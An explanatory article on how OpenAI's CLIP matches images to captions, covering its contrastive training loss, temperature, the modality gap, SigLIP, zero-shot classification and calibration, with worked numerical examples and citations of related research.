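# How CLIP matches images to captions, and where the matching fails

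## What is CLIP, and what was it built to do?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that score how well a text matches an image. OpenAI released the first version in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other turns a text into a list of the same length, and the score measures how closely the two lists agree. OpenAI trained the networks on 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. People can use CLIP to choose the best-scoring caption for an image, and so to classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to sort. Other organisations have since built many models with the same design. These are called CLIP-type models, while CLIP on its own refers to OpenAI's originals.

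The code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP* includes an example in which the model chooses a caption for a picture. The picture is OpenAI's diagram of the method, and the candidate captions are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". CLIP gives them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%, so it picks "a diagram".

Getting from the picture to those percentages takes three steps. Each network, or encoder, produces an embedding, which is the list of numbers (the vector) that stands for its input. In the model from this example an embedding has 512 entries, for images and texts alike. Next comes the match score, the cosine similarity of the two embeddings: rescale both vectors to length one, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the products. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The last step is a softmax,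 a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the picture and caption $k$, the share of that caption is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate captions.

The differences in cosine similarity can be calculated from the shares. "A diagram" got about 236 times the share of "a dog". The natural logarithm of 236 is about 5.46, and dividing by 100 gives a difference of 0.055 in cosine similarity. "A dog" scored higher than "a cat" by only 0.003. So a small lead on a scale from −1 to 1 can become near certainty after the softmax. The shares also depend on which other captions are on the list. Without "a diagram", the same similarities give "a dog" 58% and "a cat" 42%, even though the picture is still a diagram.

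### The fixed list of categories

Image classifiers of the 2010s usually ended in a linear classifier, which has one weight vector $w_k$ for each category $k$. For an image with features $x$, it scores each category by taking the dot product $w_k \cdot x$ and adding a constant, then picks the category with the highest score. It learns the weights from labelled examples, so a classifier trained on 1,000 categories cannot predict any others.

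Labelling images to train classifiers took a lot of work. When OpenAI announced *CLIP*, it noted that more than 25,000 workers had annotated 14 million images for ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, covering 22,000 kinds of object. A model trained on the usual 1,000-category portion of ImageNet could name only those categories. Building a different classifier meant creating a new dataset, attaching a new output layer and training the model further. Li, Jabri and colleagues (2016) had already argued in *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data* that this could not scale, since real applications need tens of thousands of categories and nobody can annotate thousands of images for each. OpenAI also complained that models with excellent benchmark scores often did much worse on pictures from outside the benchmark.

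CLIP keeps the linear classifier but uses caption embeddings as its weights. The embedding of "a photo of a snake" is the weight vector for snakes, and adding a category means writing another caption. A second example in OpenAI's repository does this for CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories. The program embeds 100 captions of the form "a photo of a ..." and compares one photograph with all of them. It assigns 65% to "snake", 12% to "turtle" and 4% to "sweet pepper". This procedure is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled training images for the task.

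CLIP's image embeddings can also be used in a linear probe, which helps diagnose failures. A researcher freezes the image encoder, computes embeddings for a set of labelled images, and fits a linear classifier to them without using captions. If the probe separates two kinds of image but caption matching does not, the image embeddings contain the information, and the problem lies in the text embeddings or in how the two sets of embeddings are compared. If the probe fails too, the difference may be missing from the image embeddings or present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

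### Two encoders, one space

CLIP is a dual encoder, meaning it encodes the image and the text separately and compares them only through their final embeddings. Neither encoder has access to the other's input.

OpenAI's researchers tried two kinds of image network in the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Five of their models use a ResNet, which slides small filters over the image and passes the results through many layers, with shortcuts that let a signal skip some of them. Three use a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. The model in the examples above, ViT-B/32, uses patches 32 pixels wide, so it divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches. The larger ViT-L/14 uses 14-pixel patches and divides an image of the same size into 256.

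The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The basic version has 63 million parameters in 12 layers, and OpenAI made it wider for the larger image encoders. A tokenizer puts the text in lower case and splits it into words or fragments of words, called tokens, from a vocabulary of about 49,000. The paper gives a limit of 76 tokens, but the released code sets the length to 77. Each position can draw only on the positions before it. CLIP represents the whole text with the network's output at the end-of-text marker, which comes last and so can draw on every word.

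At this point the two representations may differ in length, and nothing yet makes them comparable. CLIP multiplies each by its own learned matrix, a step known as a linear projection, and rescales the result to length one. Writing $f(x)$ for the output of the image encoder and $g(y)$ for that of the text encoder,

$$v = \frac{W_I\, f(x)}{\lVert W_I\, f(x) \rVert}, \qquad t = \frac{W_T\, g(y)}{\lVert W_T\, g(y) \rVert}, \qquad s = v \cdot t$$

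Here $v$ and $t$ are the embeddings and $s$ is their cosine similarity. Each embedding has between 512 and 1,024 entries, depending on the model. CLIP matches a caption to a picture using only these two vectors, which stay the same size however crowded the scene or complex the sentence.

### The training data

OpenAI needed far more images paired with text than existing research datasets contained. The carefully annotated datasets had around 100,000 training photos each. YFCC100M had 100 million Flickr photos, but only about 15 million of them, roughly the size of ImageNet, had a title or description in English prose.

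So they built their own dataset, WebImageText, from publicly available sources on the internet. They searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common two-word combinations, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and entries from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query so that popular subjects wouldn't dominate, and ended up with 400 million pairs. That is an average of 800 per query, and at most 4% of the queries can have reached the cap. Many subjects probably have a few hundred examples or fewer.

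The training texts are whatever people had put next to their pictures. The paper's diagram pairs a photo of a puppy with the caption "Pepper the aussie pup", which gives the dog's name and breed but leaves out everything else in the photo. Text like this is varied and easy to collect, but nobody wrote it to describe an image completely. OpenAI never released WebImageText, so outsiders have to test the models or study other web collections to learn what CLIP learned from it.

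During training, CLIP processed image-caption pairs in batches of 32,768 and adjusted its networks after each batch. The contrastive training objective raised the score of each true pair relative to the mismatched pairs in the same batch.

### Forerunners

The idea of using language to recognise categories without labelled images is older than CLIP. OpenAI traces one line of this work to 2013, when Richard Socher and co-authors at Stanford trained a model to place images in a space of word vectors and showed that it could recognise two classes missing from its training set.

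The work that OpenAI calls most inspirational came from Facebook's AI laboratory three years later. Li and colleagues trained a network on 30 million Flickr photographs to predict which phrases would appear in each photograph's English comment. Their dictionary had 142,806 phrases of one to five words, each with its own learned vector. To classify new images, they looked up the category names among the phrases and chose the one with the highest score. This gave 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, compared with 0.1% for always naming the most common category.

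Much of the shortfall came from the dictionary, which contained only 326 of the 1,000 category names. Accuracy on those 326 was 35.2%, which works out to 11.5% across all 1,000, so nearly all the correct answers seem to have come from categories in the dictionary. Li and colleagues had a method for estimating the score of an unlisted phrase from the shorter phrases inside it, but it appears to have contributed almost nothing here. CLIP has no dictionary of phrases. Its text encoder computes a vector for any string of words, including strings that never occurred in the training data.

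CLIP's training method came from medical research. Radiologists write a report on every X-ray, so hospitals already have large stocks of images with expert descriptions. In *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used such pairs to train a system called ConVIRT. It learned to pick out the true partner of each image and each text from the others in the batch. They trained one model on about 217,000 chest X-ray pairs and another on 48,000 pairs of bone images and reports. They mainly wanted a better starting point for ordinary classifiers. On all four of their medical classification tasks, the ConVIRT encoder did as well as or better than an encoder that started from ImageNet training, with only 10% as much labelled data.

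OpenAI simplified ConVIRT's method. Zhang and colleagues had started their text encoder from a language model already trained on clinical notes, whereas OpenAI trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch. ConVIRT ended each encoder with a small two-layer network, which CLIP replaces with the single matrix described above. ConVIRT also altered each image at random in five ways, including flipping, blurring and changing the brightness, and drew one sentence at random from each report. CLIP only crops the image at random, and it uses the whole text, since many web captions are a single sentence. The other large change was the amount of data, about 1,800 times as many pairs as in the chest X-ray set. OpenAI also used the matching itself to classify everyday images, with no further training.

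### Present uses

CLIP's separate encoders suit search, because a company can embed its images in advance and only has to embed the query when it arrives. The product search system in *Beyond Text* (2026) covers about 8 million items this way and runs only CLIP's text encoder at query time. Image generators also use the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use it to represent the user's prompt, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with a larger language model, T5, according to *oboro* (2025). *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most chat models that accept images rely on a pretrained vision encoder, often the one from Google's CLIP-type model SigLIP 2, though Kimi K3's developers train theirs from scratch and some recent models have no separate encoder at all.

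## How does contrastive training teach the model which caption goes with which image?

In the example with the diagram, CLIP scored three captions against one picture and turned the scores into shares. During training it does the same with the 32,768 captions in the current batch. The correct caption is the text that accompanied the picture on the web, and the texts of the other 32,767 pictures are the wrong answers, so nobody has to label anything. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes each training step as a new classification problem with 32,768 categories, each with one example and a text instead of a name.

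### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of $N$ image-text pairs. The encoders turn them into $N$ image embeddings and $N$ text embeddings, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This gives a table with one row per image and one column per text. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other $N^2-N$ entries are mismatches. CLIP's batch size is 32,768, so only 32,768 of the table's roughly 1.07 billion entries are true pairs.

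CLIP then divides every entry by the temperature, $\tau$, a positive number that it learns along with the weights of the encoders. A softmax along a row gives each text's share for that image, and a softmax down a column gives each image's share for that text. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the share that went to the true partner. It is zero when the true partner gets everything, and it grows without limit as that share shrinks. CLIP averages the loss over the rows, averages it over the columns, and takes the mean of the two:

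$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$.

Take a batch of three pairs with these similarities:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Image 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
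| Image 3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Dividing by the temperature, 0.07, turns the first row into 4.29, 2.86 and 3.14. The softmax then gives caption 1 a probability of 0.642, so the loss for that row is $-\ln 0.642$, or 0.44. The other two rows have losses of 0.52 and 0.55, and the three columns have losses of 0.53, 0.47 and 0.50. The mean of all six losses is 0.50. A model that guessed would give each caption a probability of one third, for a loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. In a batch of 32,768, the loss for guessing is 10.4.

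The derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity shows which entries training changes most. For a mismatched pair it is proportional to the entry's share in its row plus its share in its column. For a true pair it is proportional to the same sum minus 2. In the example the values are:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | −0.77 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Image 2 | 0.38 | −0.78 | 0.36 |
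| Image 3 | 0.53 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Training lowers the similarities with positive values and raises those with negative values. It most strongly lowers the similarity between image 3 and caption 1, the mismatched pair with the highest similarity (0.24). It most strongly raises the similarity between image 3 and its own caption, because that pair's lead over its closest mismatch is the smallest in the table.

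Training changes the similarity between an image and a caption by updating the weights of both encoders, which also changes the scores of other pairs. Lowering the loss across many batches therefore requires features that distinguish images and captions in general. Which features the model learns depends on the mismatched pairs in the batches. Randomly drawn web captions rarely contain the same words in a different order, so the training does little to teach word order. Some pairs treated as mismatches are actually good matches. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, give the example of several pictures of stop signs in one batch. Each picture fits the others' captions, but the loss still counts those captions as wrong answers.

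### The temperature

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, which is a narrow range for a softmax over 32,768 candidates. Even if a model scored 1 for the true caption and −1 for all the others, the true caption would get only 0.02% of the probability at a temperature of 1, because its weight would be only $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times that of each of the 32,767 others. Dividing the similarities by a lower temperature widens the differences between them. If all the wrong captions have the same similarity, the true caption's similarity must be 0.73 higher to get half of the probability at a temperature of 0.07, and 0.10 higher at 0.01.

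OpenAI started the temperature, $\tau$, at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but capped the scale, $1/\tau$, at 100 because training was unstable without a cap. CLIP reached that limit, with a final temperature of 1/100 (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Mind the Gap*). *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of the theory, reports a mathematical analysis of the best possible solutions that would explain why the temperature falls towards zero, though the analysis assumes encoders flexible enough to reach those solutions.

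A low temperature also changes which pairs the model learns from. In the three-pair example, image 3 with caption 1 accounts for 23% of the total push on mismatched pairs at a temperature of 0.07. At 0.01 it accounts for 74%, and the loss for the whole table falls from 0.50 to 0.002. So late in training, CLIP learns mostly from wrong captions that nearly match the image, and obviously wrong captions have almost no effect.

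OpenAI trained each model for 32 epochs (passes through the data), or about 390,000 steps. The largest ResNet took 18 days on 592 V100 graphics processors, and the largest Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256. Each processor computed only the part of the similarity table that it needed for its own images and texts.

### Why OpenAI dropped caption prediction

OpenAI first trained an image network and a Transformer together to predict the text that accompanied each image, word by word. The Transformer had 63 million parameters and used twice as much computation as the ResNet-50 that processed the images. Yet this captioning model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a much simpler one that predicted a "bag of words", meaning which words occurred in the text regardless of order.

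Both models had to predict the exact words of a caption, but people write very different things next to similar pictures. A model can't work out from a photo of a puppy that the dog's name is Pepper. With contrastive training, the model only has to recognise that "Pepper the aussie pup" suits the picture better than 32,767 other texts do, and the word "pup" is usually enough. OpenAI kept the bag-of-words text encoder, replaced word prediction with the contrastive objective, and found that accuracy on ImageNet rose another four times faster. Together, the two changes made it rise about twelve times faster.

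OpenAI chose its method for a twelvefold gain in training efficiency over writing captions, which mattered at the planned scale. It measured that gain by zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the answer is nearly always the name of an object. A bag of words suits that test because word order hardly matters for naming an object. The comparison doesn't show which method would learn more about relations between objects, or about anything else that takes a whole sentence to express. CLIP went back to a Transformer for encoding text, but matching captions to images still requires much less of it than writing them would.

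### What a perfect model would compute

OpenAI traces the loss to a 2016 method from metric learning, the study of how to learn useful distances between examples. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) named it InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* and used it to predict later parts of a sequence, such as a speech recording, from earlier parts. They also worked out what a model would compute if it minimised the loss perfectly.

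Their argument carries over to captions. Fix an image $x$. Draw one caption from $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of texts that accompany this image, and $N-1$ captions from $p(y)$, the distribution of texts in general. Then shuffle them. If caption $i$ is the true one, the probability of drawing this particular set is $p(y_i \mid x)$ times the product of $p(y_l)$ over all the other captions. Comparing these products for every $i$, and dividing them all by the same number, gives the probability that caption $i$ is the true one:

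$$P(i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_N) = \frac{p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j \mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's shares equal the true probabilities. CLIP's shares have the same form, with $e^{s/\tau}$ in place of each ratio. So the loss reaches its minimum when $e^{s/\tau}$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, which equals $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$. Taking logarithms,

$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \text{constant}$$

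The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if people attached texts to images at random.

If CLIP trained only along the rows, it could add a different number to each image's scores without changing the loss. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that one-way InfoNCE always leaves an arbitrary function like this in the scores. Training along the columns as well prevents this, because adding different numbers to different images would change the shares within each column. That leaves only one constant for the whole table, which is how *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states the result. The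 loss doesn't fix that constant, so a similarity of 0.25 is meaningful only in comparison with other similarities.

Dividing by $p(y)$ keeps a perfect model from favouring captions just because they are common. Suppose the text "dog" accompanies one in 1,000 pictures on the web and one in 10 pictures like the puppy photo, while "Pepper the aussie pup" accompanies one in 10 million and one in 100,000. Both texts are 100 times as frequent with pictures like this one as they are overall, so they get the same score, even though "Pepper the aussie pup" is 10,000 times rarer.

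This also explains what the shares mean when somebody uses the model. By Bayes' rule $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ equals $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ is the same for every candidate caption, so it cancels:

$$p_k = \frac{p(x \mid y_k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid y_j)}$$

This is the probability of each caption if all the candidates were equally likely before anyone looked at the picture, which they often aren't. In the CIFAR-100 example, CLIP gave "snake" 65% and "turtle" 12%. If the scores were perfect and turtles were ten times as common as snakes in the collection, the odds of snake to turtle would become 65 to 120, and "turtle" would be the better guess. Uesaka and colleagues make the same correction in the classifier they construct for their proofs, adding the logarithm of each category's frequency to its score.

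Writers often describe contrastive training as maximising the mutual information between images and texts, which is the average of the pointwise values over all true pairs. van den Oord and colleagues showed that $\log N - L$ is a lower bound on it, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $L$ is the loss for one direction. Ryu and colleagues argue that this description gives the wrong idea of why the method works. The bound never reaches the true value in a finite batch. In their example, the true value is 2 bits, but the bound is at most 1.19 with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. They also added an option to the loss for the case in which none of the candidates is the true one. This removed the arbitrary function and made the estimates much more accurate, but the resulting representations did no better on other tasks. The benefit seems to come from learning the ratio, and estimating the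 mutual information accurately adds little.

### Why one dot product can only approximate it

A real CLIP model has to produce the ideal scores from embeddings of limited length. Embeddings in ViT-B/32 have 512 entries, so each image's row of scores is a weighted sum of the same 512 lists of numbers, plus the constant. If the table of ideal scores has more than 513 linearly independent rows, no embeddings can reproduce it exactly. Uesaka and colleagues prove this for embeddings of any length $d$, where the limit is $d+1$, and they consider it infeasible to make embeddings long enough for real data.

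Inexact scores can still put the right caption first. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) gives bounds on the embedding length needed to rank every correct match above every wrong one. If no query has more than $k$ correct matches, about $2k$ entries are enough, however many items there are. The construction behind this bound needs numbers of unlimited precision, which computers don't have, so the bound only shows what is possible in principle. Still, limited embedding length doesn't by itself explain a wrong answer when only one caption is correct. It is a more serious restriction when many captions fit many pictures in overlapping ways.

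Uesaka and colleagues also tried to relax the limit by having each encoder produce a set of weighted vectors instead of a single vector, and comparing the sets with a more flexible formula. After training on 12 million web pairs, their best version averaged 79.1% linear-probe accuracy on 13 datasets, against 77.9% for an ordinary CLIP-type model. Part of this small gain may come from the extra length, since their implementation packs each set into one longer vector.

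### Judging each pair separately

SigLIP, Google's family of CLIP-type models, does without the softmax. Zhai and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. Their loss treats each entry in the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether this image and this text belong together:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(s_{ij}/\tau + b)}}$$

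Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, and $b$ is a learned number called the bias. The fraction is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a probability.

The bias is there because the answer is nearly always no. In a batch of 32,768, mismatches outnumber true pairs by 32,767 to 1, and a model that began with even odds for every entry would spend its first steps correcting that. The best possible score follows from the same counting. The odds that a given image and text are a true pair are $p(x,y)$ to $(N-1)\,p(x)\,p(y)$, so

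$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau} + b = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} - \log(N-1)$$

Like a perfect CLIP's score, a perfect SigLIP's score is the pointwise mutual information plus a constant, so the two models would rank captions identically. SigLIP's constant has a definite value, which is −10.4 for a batch of 32,768. This is close to −10, the value at which Zhai and colleagues started the bias.

Under CLIP's loss, the push on a mismatched caption depends on all the other scores in its row and column, and it fades once the true caption has a comfortable lead. Under the sigmoid loss, it depends only on the pair's own score. Because no pair needs a total over the whole batch, the work is much easier to split among many processors. This let Zhai and colleagues try batches of up to a million pairs, and they found that about 32,000 was enough. The sigmoid loss also gives each pair its own probability, so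 a model can reject every caption on a list. However, it still treats some fitting captions as mismatches, such as a caption from another photo of a stop sign, and the score is still a single dot product.

### The modality gap

The scores in the three-pair example are low. A similarity of 0.30 for a true pair means the image and caption vectors are about 73 degrees apart, and CLIP's real similarities for good matches are often around 0.30. Training does not need them to be higher, because the contrastive loss depends only on differences between similarities. Chen and colleagues show this by rewriting the loss in terms of differences such as $s_{ij}-s_{ii}$. Adding the same amount to every entry in the table therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

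Images and texts can end up far apart as a result. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and found the images and captions in separate regions of the space, with no overlap. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius 1. The researchers called this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a type of data such as images or text. They also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

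Matching can still work despite such a gap. Suppose we append an entry of 0.4 to every image embedding and −0.4 to every text embedding, then shrink the other entries so that the vectors keep length one. A similarity of $s$ becomes $0.84s - 0.16$, so 0.30 falls to 0.09, and all differences between similarities shrink by 16%. Lowering the temperature by 16% exactly offsets this shrinkage. The loss and every choice of caption are then the same as before, although images and texts now lie on opposite sides of the space.

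The contrastive loss permits a gap between image and text embeddings, but it is less clear why one always appears. Liang and colleagues attributed it to the encoders' random initial weights. The outputs of a deep network with random weights all point in nearly the same direction, and pairs of outputs from an untrained ResNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights give a different narrow cone of outputs, so CLIP's two encoders start with their embeddings in different regions. Liang and colleagues argue that training then preserves this separation. When they moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose, though this increase disappeared at higher temperatures.

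Three later experiments suggest that the starting point is not the main cause of the gap. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, started training without a gap, and one emerged anyway. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports the same result in an idealised set-up without the other suspected causes, and proposes the name "contrastive gap". Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, used only one modality. They gave two separate encoders identical starting weights and trained them to match two altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start and separated almost immediately.

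Mager and colleagues attribute the separation between image and text embeddings to the loss. The true pair's similarity, in the numerator of the softmax, pulls the matching image and caption together. The mismatched pairs in the denominator push images away from texts, and the model can partly reduce the loss by moving all the images away from all the texts. A model with one encoder for both sides can't do this. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize the effect of the loss in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*. For very large batches, the two-way loss contains a term that falls as the distributions of image and text embeddings grow apart.

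Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to the data instead. A picture contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no information about which details the writer chose. This limits how closely it can match the text, and the model compensates by pushing images and texts apart in general. To test this, they made images of digits that varied in thickness, size, colour and other attributes, then changed how many attributes the captions mentioned without changing the images. They also altered captions in a set of 12 million image-caption pairs from the web. They concluded that the imbalance of information is the main cause of both the gap and a bias towards objects over attributes.

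This probably conflicts less with the explanation from the loss than it first seems. Mager and colleagues got a gap with no obvious imbalance between the two sides, so a gap doesn't require an imbalance, though an imbalance can make one larger. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the gap grew when they weakened the correspondence between the two modalities, even though the categories stayed the same.

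Whether the gap does harm depends on the task. When CLIP picks a caption, all the candidates are texts, so an offset they share cannot change their order. But in a search through a mixed collection of images and texts, a photo used as a query will tend to score higher with other photos than with texts, even when a text is the better answer. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with a larger gap did slightly better on average, but this came from other differences, such as model size. After accounting for these, they found signs that a smaller gap goes with better performance.

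Closing the gap between image and text embeddings after training usually doesn't help. Schrodi and colleagues found that two entries of the embedding were enough to tell every image from every text. When they set the entries that differed most to zero, one after another, the gap closed, but accuracy fell sharply and only partly recovered. Shifting one set of embeddings onto the other does no better, because the two sets are arranged differently internally. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on the CIFAR-100 categories, the researchers ranked each category's neighbours once by images and once by texts. The two rankings disagreed on about half of all comparisons, about as often as unrelated rankings would.

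Changing the training looks more promising. Mager and colleagues replaced some of the image-text mismatches with mismatches between two images or two texts, so that the model could no longer lower the loss by moving images as a group away from texts. In a test limited to one model and a modest amount of further training on MS COCO, this shrank CLIP's gap and gave higher zero-shot accuracy on four other datasets than the ordinary loss did. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's effects and remedies vary by task.

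### Does the loss distort distances between images?

CLIP's loss never compares two images. Several researchers concluded from this that distances between image embeddings must be unreliable, and that CLIP is therefore poorly suited to finding similar pictures. They usually argue that if two photos of cats both have a similarity of 0.3 with the text "cat", both lie on a circle around the text embedding, but they could be close together or far apart on it. Experiments seemed to support this conclusion. On an easy collection of cat and dog photos, CLIP found the right pictures almost perfectly from a text but much less reliably from another picture. A 2025 method got better results by converting the query picture into a word-like vector and searching with that.

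Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the argument and the evidence. They point out that training compares each image with many texts. A second text puts the image on a second circle, which narrows down its position. In a space with $d$ dimensions, an image's similarities to $d$ texts fully determine its embedding, provided that no text embedding is a linear combination of the others. The similarities between images and texts therefore determine all the distances between images.

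This rebuts the claim that the distances between images are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are good. If the text embeddings lie close together, as the gap between image and text embeddings suggests, recovering an image's position from them can magnify small errors. Two models with nearly the same image-text scores could therefore still disagree noticeably about the distances between images.

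Herzog and Wang's experiments give stronger evidence. They repeated the cat-and-dog test with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are image encoders that learn from images alone. They measured mean average precision, which is 100 when every search lists all the correct pictures first. With a picture as the query, CLIP scored 87.1, DINOv2 81.8 and DINOv3 84.3. With text as the query, CLIP scored 99.3. CLIP's lack of image-image comparison in training therefore doesn't explain its weaker result with pictures, because models trained to compare images did worse. Herzog and Wang attribute that result to ambiguous queries. A photo of a cat on a sofa doesn't show whether the searcher wants cats or sofas, whereas the word "cat" does.

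They then kept only the directions in the embedding space along which captions with different ImageNet category names vary most, and measured the distances between images there. Average precision over 13 datasets rose from 53.7 to 61.3 for CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with 57.0 for the conversion method. The gain was about as large for SigLIP 2, which, unlike CLIP, trains on comparisons between images. But on driving scenes labelled by weather, the same step lowered CLIP's precision by 2.3 points, because it discards whatever doesn't help name the main object.

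In a comparison less favourable to CLIP, Herzog and Wang classified images by their similarity to a few labelled examples, without using text. With 16 examples per category, SigLIP averaged 82.5% over 11 datasets, DINOv2 78.2% and CLIP ViT-B/16 73.5%. Training on image-text pairs alone, as SigLIP does, can therefore produce very good distances between images. The models learned from different data, so we can't tell from these scores whether CLIP's loss caused its lower result. Herzog and Wang say that, strictly speaking, their experiments don't disprove the hypothesis.

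## How does the trained model pick a caption, and how often is it right?

To classify images with CLIP, the user writes a list of candidate captions, and the text encoder embeds each one once. The program stores these vectors. For each image, as with the diagram, the model embeds the image, takes the cosine similarity with every stored vector, multiplies by the scale of 100, applies the softmax and picks the caption with the largest share. The scaling and the softmax never change the order of the captions, so the similarities alone are enough to find the best match. Each new image needs one pass through the image encoder and one dot product per caption. Because wording affects accuracy, users commonly write several captions for each category and average their embeddings into one vector, as *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) describes. Researchers still test new image encoders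 this way. For example, *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) builds its ImageNet classifier from the 1,000 category names.

The stored caption vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier, so OpenAI describes the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another. OpenAI credits Lei Ba and co-authors (2015) with the first zero-shot classifier of this kind. Unlike an ordinary linear classifier's, CLIP's weight vectors all have length one, so no category can score higher just because its vector is longer. CLIP also lacks the added constants that an ordinary classifier can use to favour common categories.

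CLIP assigns every point in the embedding space to one of the listed captions, so it picks a caption for every image, even when none of them fits.

### What the percentages compare

Suppose a photograph shows a wolf, and its similarities with "a photo of a wolf", "a photo of a husky" and "a photo of a cat" are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20. CLIP multiplies these by 100 to get 28, 25 and 20. Since $e^{28}$ is about 20 times $e^{25}$ and about 3,000 times $e^{20}$, the softmax gives the three captions probabilities of 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%.

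If the user leaves the wolf caption off the list, the husky caption's share rises to 99.3%, which is higher than the correct wolf caption's share was before. The photograph's similarity to the husky caption hasn't changed, but the only other caption left is the cat. A share of 99.3% means that the husky caption fits much better than the cat caption, but both can be wrong.

CLIP's accuracy also depends on the list of names it chooses from. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, tested CLIP on photographs from 20 categories of ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. With only those 20 names on the list, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP was right 85.5% of the time. With all 100 names, its accuracy on the same photographs fell to 70.7%. The larger ViT-L/14 version's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.6%.

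### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 answers with a share of 80% should be correct. Levine, Pikus and colleagues tested this on open versions of CLIP retrained by other groups in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They sorted the answers into ten bands by share and measured the gap between average share and accuracy in each band. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

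Models trained on 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from the web had an average gap of 3 to 7 percentage points. Two models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs had an average gap of about 27 points.

Much of the error came from the scale. Levine and colleagues found the best correction for each model using labelled ImageNet pictures, then applied it unchanged to other datasets and captions. For the two models they plotted, they divided the scaled similarities by about 1.35 and 1.55, which is the same as lowering the scale from 100 to about 74 and 65. The average gap fell to between 1 and 3 points for the web-scale models and to 6 to 8 points for the other two. The best correction was nearly the same for lists of 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 categories. Fitting it separately to labelled pictures from each task worked even better, but the task is then no longer zero-shot.

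*C-TPT* (2024) reports that captions with similar accuracy can have quite different calibration errors (gaps between the model's confidence and its accuracy), depending on how widely their embeddings spread out. It also reports that optimising the caption wording for each test image made the model overconfident.

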